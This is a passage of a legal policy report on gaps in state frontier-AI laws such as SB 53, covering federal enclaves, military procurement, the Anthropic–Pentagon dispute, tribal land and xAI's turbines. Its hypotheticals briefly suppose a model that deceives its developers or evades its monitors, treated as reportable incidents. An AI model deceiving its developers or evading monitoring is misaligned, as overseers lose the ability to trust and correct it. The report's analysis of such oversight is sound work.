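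*Howard* and *Evans* give only limited support for applying current state law in federal enclaves. Congress had authorized the tax in *Howard*, and *Evans* concerned voting rights, not state regulation of business. In 1973, after both decisions, the Supreme Court wrote in a case about liquor sold on Mississippi bases that the grant of exclusive power to Congress, "by its own weight, bars state regulation without specific congressional action". In 2019 it again described enclave law as the state law in force when the land was transferred. Federal trial courts have followed that rule in dozens of employment cases. California would probably lose if it relied on *Howard* alone to enforce a 2025 workplace rule on exclusively federal land.

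Leasing federal land to a private company doesn't change whether state law applies there. Louisiana tried to tax oil equipment that private companies had put on an Air Force base under a federal lease. Ball recounts that the Supreme Court rejected the tax in *Humble Pipe Line v. Waggonner* (1964) because the government still had exclusive jurisdiction over land it had leased for profit. A data center on the same kind of lease would be in the same position.

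### How much land is affected

The federal government owns roughly 30% of the land in the United States, but on nearly all national forests and grazing ranges it is only the owner and lacks enclave jurisdiction. DeVeaux, using a figure from another law article, writes that more than 5,000 enclaves cover roughly 30% of the country's land, or over 659 million acres, which would be a huge gap in state AI law if it were right. That figure is almost exactly the share the government owns, so it counts every national forest and grazing range as an enclave.

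The official figures for area are far lower. *Federal Legislative Jurisdiction*, a chapter in the Public Land Law Review Commission's 1970 report to Congress, also counts more than 5,000 places under exclusive federal power, but puts their combined area at almost six million acres, about a quarter of 1% of the country. A study published in 1969 used a wider definition and found that 7% of federal property had enclave status in 1960. More than half of that was concurrent land, where state law still applied, and almost all of the concurrent land was in Alaska and Hawaii. Some state laws did not apply on the other 3% of federal property. The government owned about a third of the country at the time, so this was about 1% of all land, and base closures have probably reduced it since. The smaller area does not undermine DeVeaux's legal argument, because his estimate that more than a million people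 live in enclaves is close to the commission's count.

Military bases are much more likely than forests to be enclaves, so enclaves make up a larger share of the places where agencies want to put data centers. *Summary of Federal Landholding Agencies' Data Related to Jurisdiction*, from a 1956 federal study, covers 574 Army military installations. The federal government had exclusive jurisdiction over 41% of them and was merely the owner of 30%. Another 84 had mixed status, so the applicable law could change from one side of a street to the other. The proportions also varied by state, and in California the Army was merely the owner of 96% of its acreage.

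### The sites on offer for AI

The Energy Department has asked for proposals to build data centers at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The Army has sought developers for Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Air Force has offered land at Edwards in California and at four other bases. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, describes the Energy Department and Army projects and the rules a developer would face, but doesn't give the jurisdictional status of any site.

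The government assembled the four Energy Department sites mostly in the 1940s and early 1950s, so the 1940 act applies, and none of them is an enclave unless a federal official accepted jurisdiction. South Carolina's code cedes exclusive jurisdiction over land that the United States acquires with the state's consent, for as long as the government owns it, but that doesn't prove that anyone accepted jurisdiction over Savannah River. A case note in the code describes a murder on federal property that the state could prosecute because there was no evidence that the federal government had properly accepted jurisdiction.

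Tennessee keeps fewer powers over land it cedes. Under the Tennessee Code's *Jurisdiction reserved by state when cessions made to United States* (2017), the state keeps its powers over taxation and family law and shares the power to enforce criminal law. It keeps no general power to regulate business, so a future Tennessee law on frontier AI would not apply on land ceded under those terms. According to OSHA (2018), the federal workplace safety agency, the Energy Department asked it or its Tennessee counterpart to take over worker safety on six parcels at a technology park near the laboratory in Oak Ridge, and Tennessee had already taken over others. Those parcels had left the department's control, so they are weak evidence of who has jurisdiction over the laboratory's own land. The notices of acceptance, if officials filed them, would settle that question there and at Idaho and Paducah.

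The Army sites are more varied. The Army founded Fort Bragg in 1918, so its oldest tracts come under the earlier presumption and are probably under exclusive federal jurisdiction. It began assembling Fort Hood in 1942, and Texas requires a written federal application before it cedes any jurisdiction. Fort Bliss grew over many decades and lies in two states, so a developer there would have to check the exact parcel. Dugway was also founded in 1942, and Utah's general law, unlike that of most states, offered exclusive jurisdiction over public land set aside for federal use. But the 1956 study found that the Army held 94% of its testing and proving grounds, by area, only as a landowner. If the study counted Dugway in that category, most of the site was probably ordinary federal property then, because its roughly 800,000 acres would not fit in the remaining 6%.

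The status of these eight sites matters little for frontier AI rules today because none is in California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier laws. Edwards, in California, matters more because a parcel there could fall inside or outside SB 53's territory.

### What an "applicable" law is

Army leases for these projects can last up to 50 years. Doran and colleagues report that the tenant must complete environmental reviews, accept federal inspections, restore the land at the end and comply with all applicable federal, state and local laws.

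A tenant's promise in its lease to follow applicable state and local law adds little on land that the government merely owns, because state law binds the tenant anyway. On an old enclave, a new state rule isn't applicable, so a tenant that ignores it hasn't broken the promise. The state could argue that the clause means the laws that would normally apply to such a business, since otherwise it would have almost no effect there. But the clause would still cover the old state laws that survived the transfer and the newer ones that Congress has let in, so a court could give it some effect without accepting the state's reading. Even if the state won, it probably couldn't enforce the lease because it didn't sign it, though the Army could.

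The problem grows with time. If a tenant takes a 50-year lease in 2027 on a parcel ceded in 1918, the state law preserved there will be at least 159 years old when the lease ends.

### One data center on three parcels

Suppose Larkspur, the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples, leases part of a disused Army depot in California and builds a data center there with its own gas turbines. The depot has three parcels. California ceded all its power over the first in 1938, except the right to serve court papers. It shares full power over the second with the federal government, which merely owns the third. Larkspur's head office stays in San Francisco.

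| Rule or event | Ceded in 1938 | Concurrent jurisdiction | Merely owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 duty to report incidents | Applies to Larkspur | Applies | Applies |
| SB 53 protection for a whistleblower who works on the parcel | Probably doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Building code | The 1938 code, perhaps with later updates, plus lease terms | Current state code | Current state code |
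| Air permit for the turbines | Required | Required | Required |
| Fatal accident at work | Current state compensation law; federal safety inspectors | Current state compensation law; state or federal inspectors | Current state compensation law; state inspectors |
| Theft of model weights | Federal prosecutors, who can borrow current state crimes | State or federal prosecutors | State prosecutors, or federal ones for federal crimes |

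The entries for parcels under concurrent jurisdiction and parcels the federal government merely owns hold only if no federal statute conflicts with the state rule. Local zoning is the most likely to be preempted, because a federal agency that has approved a data center on its own land won't readily let a county forbid it.

SB 53's reporting duty still applies to models run on the 1938 parcel because it falls on the company, wherever its chips are. Larkspur's compliance staff work in San Francisco, so any failure to report would happen there. The Supreme Court has compared a federal enclave to the territory of another state. On that comparison, California can require Larkspur to report on a model running at the depot just as it can for one running in Texas. The duty to publish a safety framework still applies for the same reason.

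Whistleblower protection is different because it governs what happens to a person at work. If an engineer on the 1938 parcel reports that a model is evading its monitors and Larkspur fires her, her claim under SB 53 would arise in the enclave. In employment cases, courts have usually looked at where the employee worked, even when the company had offices outside the enclave. In *Allison v. Boeing* (2012), an employee at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico said that his employer had fired him for reporting fraud to the Air Force. A federal appeals court threw out his state claims because New Mexico had not recognized them when it ceded the land. DeVeaux cites similar rulings in California, Missouri and Kansas. California's general whistleblower statute would not help the engineer because the state passed it long after 1938. Federal law would protect her if she had complained about workplace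 safety, but a complaint about a dangerous model is harder to bring under that protection. Larkspur would still have to provide the internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires, but she would use it at her own risk.

Air permit requirements apply on all three parcels because a section of the Clean Air Act, cited by the AI Now Institute, subjects federal facilities to state and local air rules, including the permit process. On the 1938 parcel, California's old building code would survive, like the planking rule in *Sadrakula*, and the state could argue under *Paul* that later revisions also apply if they rest on the same basic statute. Whether or not that argument succeeded, Larkspur's insurers and its federal landlord would probably insist on a modern standard.

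### The Presidio of San Francisco

A developer could operate in a federal enclave without being on a military base. California ceded the Presidio, two square miles of San Francisco, to the federal government in 1897. The Army has since left, and the Presidio now has parkland, homes, shops and offices. DeVeaux once defended a tenant there against eviction under California's 1872 statute, which survived as federal law. He notes that a bicycle sold at a shop in the Presidio comes with no implied warranty, because California adopted the modern law of sales in 1965, after ceding the land. Industrial Light & Magic, the film-effects company, employed more than 1,500 people on the site. When one of its workers sued under California's employment-discrimination law, a federal court ruled in 2009 that the law didn't apply there.

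If Larkspur moved its whole San Francisco staff a few miles to the Presidio and kept its chips in Texas, its employees would probably lose SB 53's whistleblower protections. They could keep their homes, and the company could keep its customers. This is the cheapest way in this report to avoid any part of SB 53, and a company might move for unrelated reasons and discover the legal effect later.

The effect on incident reports is less certain. With no office on ordinary California land, Larkspur could argue that the state was regulating conduct inside an enclave. California would reply that the Presidio is still part of the state, as *Howard* held for the plant in Louisville, and that Larkspur sells to Californians throughout the state. That reply is strong for a model on sale but much weaker for an unreleased model that Larkspur uses only within the Presidio. In that case, California might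 have no rule it could enforce. New York's RAISE Act would still apply if engineers in Manhattan used the model too. Federal criminal law, the California crimes it borrows, export controls and current injury law would apply in any case, but none of them would require Larkspur to report that a model had deceived its developer.

California's unfair-competition law might cover smaller developers that SB 53's penalties miss, but it probably would not apply in the Presidio either. In 2007, a federal court refused to apply it in a California enclave that predates the statute.

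### Closing the gap

The federal government can return jurisdiction to a state, which lawyers call retrocession. A state can't take it back without federal consent, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Unzeuta* (1930) after Nebraska tried to do so at Fort Robinson. Congress has since authorized several departments to return jurisdiction without a new statute, including the military departments and, for national parks, the Interior Department. The Army could therefore give California concurrent jurisdiction over the 1938 parcel before Larkspur signed a lease, without changing jurisdiction over the rest of the depot. Interior could do the same for the Presidio.

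Agencies have mostly kept their enclaves, usually for reasons of military security. The 1956 study found that base commanders liked exclusive jurisdiction, but that their fears of local interference often rested on "theoretical analysis" rather than experience. The Army preferred to own industrial installations without having jurisdiction over them. That year a federal committee recommended the same arrangement for most federal property, and President Eisenhower endorsed its report. A commercial data center is similar to an industrial plant, and the security argument for exempting it from state reporting rules is weak. The argument is stronger for a classified facility, though federal law would still be supreme there under concurrent jurisdiction.

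Congress could close this gap in every enclave by adopting current state law, as it did for crimes. DeVeaux proposes an Assimilative Labor Act that would give private employees in enclaves the rights in their state's current labor statutes. The act would restore SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are part of California's Labor Code, but not its reporting duties for a company based entirely in an enclave. Congress would need to include state laws on frontier AI to restore those. DeVeaux also suggests that federal judges borrow modern state court decisions for enclaves, but judges can't create SB 53's statutory reporting system case by case. Any act adopting state AI law in enclaves would have to be consistent with the preemption bills, since it would achieve nothing in the Presidio if Congress had voided that law everywhere.

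Lease terms are the quickest remedy for the sites now on offer. A lease could require the tenant to follow the state's current frontier AI and whistleblower laws as if the land were private, and let the state and the tenant's employees sue to enforce this. It could also require the tenant to give the leasing agency a copy of each safety report. Doran and colleagues warn that giving the government incomplete or inaccurate information can lead to enforcement under federal fraud laws, so a tenant that submitted a false report would risk that as well as eviction. Agencies should add these terms before they sign, because a tenant with 50 years left on its lease has little reason to accept them later.

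California could also act without the federal government by placing more of SB 53's duties on the company instead of the workplace. It could require any developer that does business in the state outside federal enclaves to adopt a companywide policy against retaliation, report every complaint to the Office of Emergency Services, and pay a penalty for breaking the policy anywhere. An engineer in the Presidio might still be unable to sue, but the state could enforce these requirements against the company. A developer with no sales, staff or contracts outside the enclave could still avoid them, and only federal action would reach it.

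## AI used by the military and other federal agencies

California can't tell the Army or any other federal agency how to use AI, whether the computers are in a federal enclave or a rented office in Sacramento. It can still regulate the company that built the model, within limits the Supreme Court has set in cases on intergovernmental immunity. Beyond those limits, the federal government oversees its own use, and the supplier can try to add conditions to its contract.

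### What a state can require of a federal supplier

Intergovernmental immunity, the rule that protects federal work from state interference, began with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Maryland had taxed the notes of the Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, reasoning that a state that could tax a federal institution could destroy it. Today a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against the government or those it deals with. Otherwise, federal contractors must obey the same state laws as everyone else.

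The closest precedent for AI reporting is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). To keep cheap liquor sold on Air Force bases out of the rest of the state, North Dakota required out-of-state distillers to report their monthly shipments to the bases and label each bottle for use there only. All nine justices upheld the reporting rule, and five upheld the labeling rule. The rules applied to the suppliers, not the Air Force, and the state's liquor laws as a whole treated the military no worse than other buyers. SB 53 is easier to defend because it requires developers to report to California no matter who their customers are.

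Washington State lost a similar case in *United States v. Washington* (2022). The state had made it easier for sick workers to win compensation, but only if they had worked for federal contractors at Hanford, a former plutonium site. The Court unanimously struck down the law because it put costs on the federal government that other employers in the state didn't bear. A state fee charged only to AI developers with Pentagon contracts would fail for the same reason.

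A state can also interfere by controlling the supplier's work. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas convicted a builder of starting work for the Air Force without a state license. The Court threw out the conviction because the license requirement would have let Arkansas review the Air Force's choice of builder. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on similar reasoning against a California ban on private immigration detention centers. States therefore have room to require disclosure from Larkspur but hardly any to block its sales to the Army.

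| State rule, applied to Larkspur's sales to the Army | Likely result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents, as other developers must | Valid, unless federal secrecy rules forbid the disclosure | *North Dakota* |
| Get a state license before supplying a model | Invalid | *Leslie Miller* |
| Never supply a model for military targeting | Invalid | The detention-center ruling |
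| Pay a fee that only federal contractors owe | Invalid | *Washington* |
| Pay damages to people the model injures | Depends on who chose the dangerous feature | *Boyle*, below |

### SB 53's exception for federal contracts

SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Larkspur would be excused only from the duty that conflicted, and "strictly" suggests that it would have to be unable to obey both the law and the contract. If the Army classified everything about a model Larkspur built for it, Larkspur could withhold the public report that SB 53 normally requires with a new model, but it would still have to publish its safety framework.

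A clause long standard in Pentagon contracts may make the exception wider than it looks. The clause forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages it. If a model deceives Larkspur's engineers while they are adapting it for the Army, in a way that SB 53 makes reportable, Larkspur could argue that the clause conflicts with its duty to report. California could reply that there is no conflict until the company has asked for approval and been refused. The legislature could settle this by requiring the company to ask for approval and to tell the Office of Emergency Services if the officer refuses.

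A developer that sells to the government through another company may not qualify for SB 53's federal contract exception. The Pentagon got Anthropic's Claude models through partner companies' platforms, and a contract between the Army and a defense software firm isn't a contract with the developer. Federal secrecy law would still override SB 53 for classified information.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to a federal authority or to the state attorney general. A federal secrecy clause could bar reports to the attorney general, but an engineer could still take a classified concern to a federal official with the right clearance.

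SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out. A lawful airstrike that killed 60 people with a model's help would therefore not count. If the Army lost control of a model and someone was hurt, Larkspur would still have to report it, because the duty to report that kind of incident doesn't depend on the definition. But the reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, and Larkspur may never discover one on a classified network.

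### When someone sues the supplier

David Boyle, a Marine copilot, drowned in 1983 when his helicopter crashed off Virginia. His father argued that Boyle had survived the impact but couldn't open the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

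Larkspur could rarely use this defense for its standard model, because the Army buys that model as it comes and approves no precise specifications for its training. But suppose the Army ordered a version that answers questions about explosives, and a soldier used it to build a bomb. Because the Army chose the dangerous feature, Larkspur would have a strong defense if it had told the Army what it knew about the risk. The defense matters more because soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The defense blocks only claims for damages, so Larkspur would still have to comply with SB 53.

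### Exemptions written into AI laws

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that companies supply, or anyone uses, "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the institution, so it covers a private contractor working for an army but not a police force investigating burglaries. Under the act's explanatory recitals, a company that sells the same image-analysis system to a defense ministry and to insurers has to comply with the act, although the ministry's military use stays exempt. If an army lends a military system to flood rescuers, whoever uses it for the rescue has to make sure that it complies.

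A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore still has duties on testing and incident reports, even if armies buy the model too. A gap is more likely when a company trains a version for one army and sells it to nobody else. The exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so the European Commission could argue that the duties on models still apply, but it would have little chance in practice of inspecting such a version. National parliaments could write rules for these models, since the act leaves national security to them.

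The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, has a broader exemption. It doesn't cover national defense, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. When a government relies on the national security exemption, the treaty's requirement of independent oversight doesn't apply either.

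### The oversight that remains

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It also applies only to weapons, so a language model that just recommends targets to an officer can fall outside it.

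A secretary can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Congress did require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change, and to report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and fields. The committees are the strongest outside check because they control the money, but they get most of their information from the officials they oversee.

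The Pentagon's inspector general can audit any AI program and interview the people who run it, but a statute lets the defense secretary stop an audit on national security grounds, with notice to Congress. Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

Civilian agencies disclose more about their AI use than the military does. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires them to publish yearly lists of their AI uses and to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect benefits, before relying on them. Agencies can waive the tests but must publish a summary of their waivers. The memo exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from the lists, and it doesn't cover national security systems.

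If an Army model that recommends targets kept mistaking ambulances for trucks, Army testers might notice, and a congressional committee might hear of it in a classified briefing. Regulators in California and the EU, and the public, would probably learn of it only from a leak or a visible disaster.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier's contract can also limit what the government does with a model. The clearest test so far began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. The terms covering the Pentagon's use already allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most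 of the remaining limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a profile of nearly everyone.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day a Pentagon official wrote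 to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under a 2010 law on sabotage by "an adversary". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

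A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This exclusion was made under a 2018 law that refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that there had been a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation overseas. They concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

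The judges disagreed about how much those incidents proved. Lin found that one refusal occurred when a health agency used the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic helped fix the problem, and that the company had told the Pentagon it did not object to the overseas operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions described different threats.

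The exclusion under the 2018 law still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

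### Whether a company's terms can do the work of a rule

Anthropic's terms limited the Pentagon on paper until the Pentagon decided it no longer wanted them, but the company had no way to check whether officers were complying. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Its main sanction was to stop supplying newer models. A state inspector with no right to enter the building or power to fine anyone would be in much the same position.

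The terms also bound only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal could deny the military a particular model, but it couldn't prevent surveillance or autonomous attacks with a competitor's. A statute would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. If Congress banned AI surveillance of Americans, the ban would immediately limit what the Pentagon could do under every contract with an "all lawful uses" clause.

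Claude's training was probably a stronger safeguard than the contract, since a model that refuses a task will refuse it on a classified network too. But the appeals court counted these built-in restrictions as evidence of risk. If the ruling stands, a developer that makes its limits hard to remove gives the Pentagon a better legal reason to exclude it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic presented evidence that the exclusion could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. When the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

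Unlike a quiet contract, the refusal produced a public record of what the Pentagon wanted, what the model's maker thought unsafe and how little the maker could see. Few other sources give outsiders as much information about military use of frontier AI.

### Why governments exempt themselves

Governments defend these exemptions on grounds of secrecy, speed and democratic accountability. A public report on a military model's weaknesses would help an enemy exploit them. An officer under attack can't wait for a regulator or a supplier. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the military called during an operation, an idea commanders understandably disliked. The accountability argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy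 Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

These are good reasons to keep California and Anthropic out of military operations, but weak reasons to have no independent check. Secrecy limits who may read a safety report, but cleared inspectors can read a classified one. Speed matters during an attack, but officials test a model weeks or months before fielding it. Elections make a president accountable only for what voters can find out, and nearly all the relevant information is secret.

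The United States already has an independent check of this kind for nuclear weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose cleared experts inspect the Energy Department's weapons sites. The board publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must respond publicly. Congress could create a similar body for frontier models used in national security work. It would have access to test results and incident reports and would have to publish how many serious incidents it had reviewed, but it would have no say over individual operations. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, and it can't work properly when presidents leave its seats empty. An AI board would therefore also need a fixed minimum number of members and the power to delay deployment of a model that had failed its tests.

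## Tribal land, state borders and overruled cities

A developer looking for a gap inside the United States might also try tribal land, a neighboring state, or a city whose rules the state legislature has overridden. Online lenders once used ties to tribes to avoid state limits on interest. A recent example involving a state border is Elon Musk's xAI, which runs a data center in Tennessee on gas turbines in Mississippi. Both arrangements eventually faced legal action, though in Mississippi private plaintiffs had to bring it.

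### Who makes the rules on a reservation

The United States recognizes more than 570 Native American tribes. They governed themselves before the country existed, and their authority to govern doesn't come from the states. A state therefore generally can't regulate a tribe or its members on their reservation unless Congress allows it. Federal law, including export controls and the Clean Air Act, usually applies there.

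A state's power over non-members on a reservation depends on the state, federal and tribal interests at stake. In *White Mountain Apache Tribe v. Bracker* (1980), Arizona tried to tax a non-Indian logging company that worked on tribal land. The Supreme Court rejected the taxes because the federal government already supervised the logging closely and Arizona provided little in return. That same month, the Court let Washington State tax cigarettes that reservation shops sold to non-members, because the shops were offering those customers a way to avoid the tax.

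California has somewhat more power on reservations than most states, but not the kind it would need to enforce SB 53 there. Congress gave the state criminal jurisdiction on reservations in 1953, but in *California v. Cabazon Band* (1987) the Supreme Court ruled that this didn't include the power to regulate, so California couldn't apply its bingo rules to tribal games. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, so a court would almost certainly treat it as regulation.

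Tribes can regulate non-members too, within limits the Court set in *Montana v. United States* (1981). The Crow Tribe had banned hunting and fishing by non-members throughout its reservation, including on land they owned. The Court ruled that a tribe generally can't regulate non-members on their own land, with two exceptions. A tribe may regulate non-members who deal with it commercially, for example through a lease. It may also regulate conduct that threatens its political integrity, its economic security, or its health or welfare.

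A company that leased tribal land for a data center would fit the exception for commercial dealings. The tribe could require it to report dangerous incidents, through the lease or by tribal statute, and could also refuse to let it in. If the company instead bought a parcel from a non-member inside the reservation, the tribe would probably need to show a serious threat to regulate it, but state law would usually apply there.

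### What tribes have done about data centers

Tribes' recent decisions don't suggest that they want to offer AI companies an escape from regulation. Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Tribes*, a brief for the University of Oklahoma, reports that the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma banned data center development on its lands in March 2026, including "inquiries" and "discussions", after a start-up asked it to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation's council considered a bill in fall 2025 that included a data center, but the bill failed after citizens got involved. The Cherokee Nation set up a task force to study how data centers would affect its economy and natural resources.

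As of 1 May, Fitzpatrick knew of no other tribe that had enacted a law on AI data centers. She recommends that tribes consider zoning, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and requirements that companies bring their own power. She warns that data centers won't suit some tribes because those tribes have little land or poor grid connections. None of the 16 federal sites that the Energy Department has identified for data centers is on tribal land.

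The brief covers buildings and their demand for power and water, not the models inside them. Tribes have used their authority over land, but there is no comparable record on AI safety.

### The lenders' experiment

Some online lenders made small loans at rates far above state limits through businesses that tribes owned, at least on paper. The lenders then argued that only tribal and federal law applied.

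New York ordered a group of online lenders to stop in 2013. Two tribes with lending businesses sued the state, arguing that the loans took place on their reservations, where staff approved them. In *Otoe-Missouria Tribe v. New York State Department of Financial Services* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to block the state's campaign. The borrowers had never left New York, and the tribes hadn't shown that the state was regulating activity on tribal land. The court was ruling only on a temporary order, so it didn't finally decide whether New York's interest cap applied.

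*Gingras v. Think Finance* (2019) went further. Two Vermont women had borrowed from Plain Green, a lender owned by the Chippewa Cree Tribe in Montana. The same appeals court treated the loans as activity outside the reservation and ruled that a court could order tribal officials to obey Vermont law. It also refused to enforce contract terms requiring private arbitration under tribal law alone, because they took away borrowers' federal and state rights.

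In both cases, state law applied because of the customers. The bingo players in *Cabazon* traveled to the reservation, while the borrowers stayed at home. People who pay for an AI model over the internet are in the same position as the borrowers. If Larkspur put its chips on a reservation and sold access to New Yorkers, New York's RAISE Act would still apply because of those sales.

Tribal ownership would still make a fine harder to collect. A tribe has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it without its consent or permission from Congress, and a business that is truly an arm of the tribe shares that immunity. New York could seek an order against the tribal officials who ran the business, but it probably couldn't collect a $1 million penalty from the tribe. It could collect from Larkspur if Larkspur was the developer.

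Courts also examine whether a lender's ties to a tribe are real. In 2016 the California Supreme Court ruled that a lender claiming tribal immunity has to prove its connection to the tribe, partly by showing who controls the business and where the money goes. Scott Tucker ran a large payday-lending business from Kansas and made deals that gave tribes about 1% of the revenue. A jury convicted him in 2017, and he was sentenced to more than 16 years in prison.

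The lending cases are much less useful for judging a model that nobody outside the reservation uses. Suppose Larkspur moved its whole business onto a California reservation and used an unreleased model there to design software. Courts would have to weigh California's interest in preventing a catastrophe against the tribe's interest in governing its land, and they might find that SB 53 does not apply. California would have a better argument than Arizona had about logging roads, because a catastrophe would spread beyond the reservation, but the outcome is uncertain. The tribe could require the reports itself or agree with California on shared rules, as tribes and states already do for casinos. Congress could also settle the matter by naming tribal land in a federal frontier law.

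### xAI's turbines in two states

xAI's Colossus data centers are in Memphis. The first one ran partly on more than 30 temporary gas turbines under a 364-day exemption, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits there, relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that the NAACP, the civil rights organization, says typically means things like construction equipment. In July 2025 the department approved 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and a local group appealed, and a county board dismissed the appeal by 6 votes to 1.

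xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line from Tennessee, in Southaven, Mississippi, so the permit decision went to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. Tennessee could not inspect or license the plant, although the pollution crosses the border. It could sue xAI in federal court under the Clean Air Act or ask the Environmental Protection Agency, which approves and can enforce each state's air plan, to step in.

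MDEQ told xAI that it needed no air permit for the turbines because they were "mobile" (mounted on trailers) and "temporary" (each would run for less than 12 months). *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cites the plaintiffs' figures that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. The number of turbines grew from 18 in August 2025 to 69 by July 2026, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026). MDEQ said in May that xAI didn't have to tell it about additions.

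xAI probably gained little from the border on this point, because regulators in both states accepted much the same argument. But the border split one project between two permitting offices, so Memphis residents had to take their complaints about the second plant to another state.

The EPA's position shifted. In the introduction to a gas turbine rule published in January 2026, it explained that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary. The NAACP quotes the agency as adding that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. But the EPA didn't require xAI to get a permit. In July, Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* that the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, had later backed a federal attempt to end the lawsuit against the company.

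The NAACP had filed that lawsuit in April under a section of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens, as well as states, sue polluters. The act generally requires a new source that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant to have a permit and use the best available controls. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) estimates that the 27 turbines then in place could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. Penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If a judge counted the plant as a single violation lasting a year, the maximum would be about $45 million. Residents brought a separate class action over the noise, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

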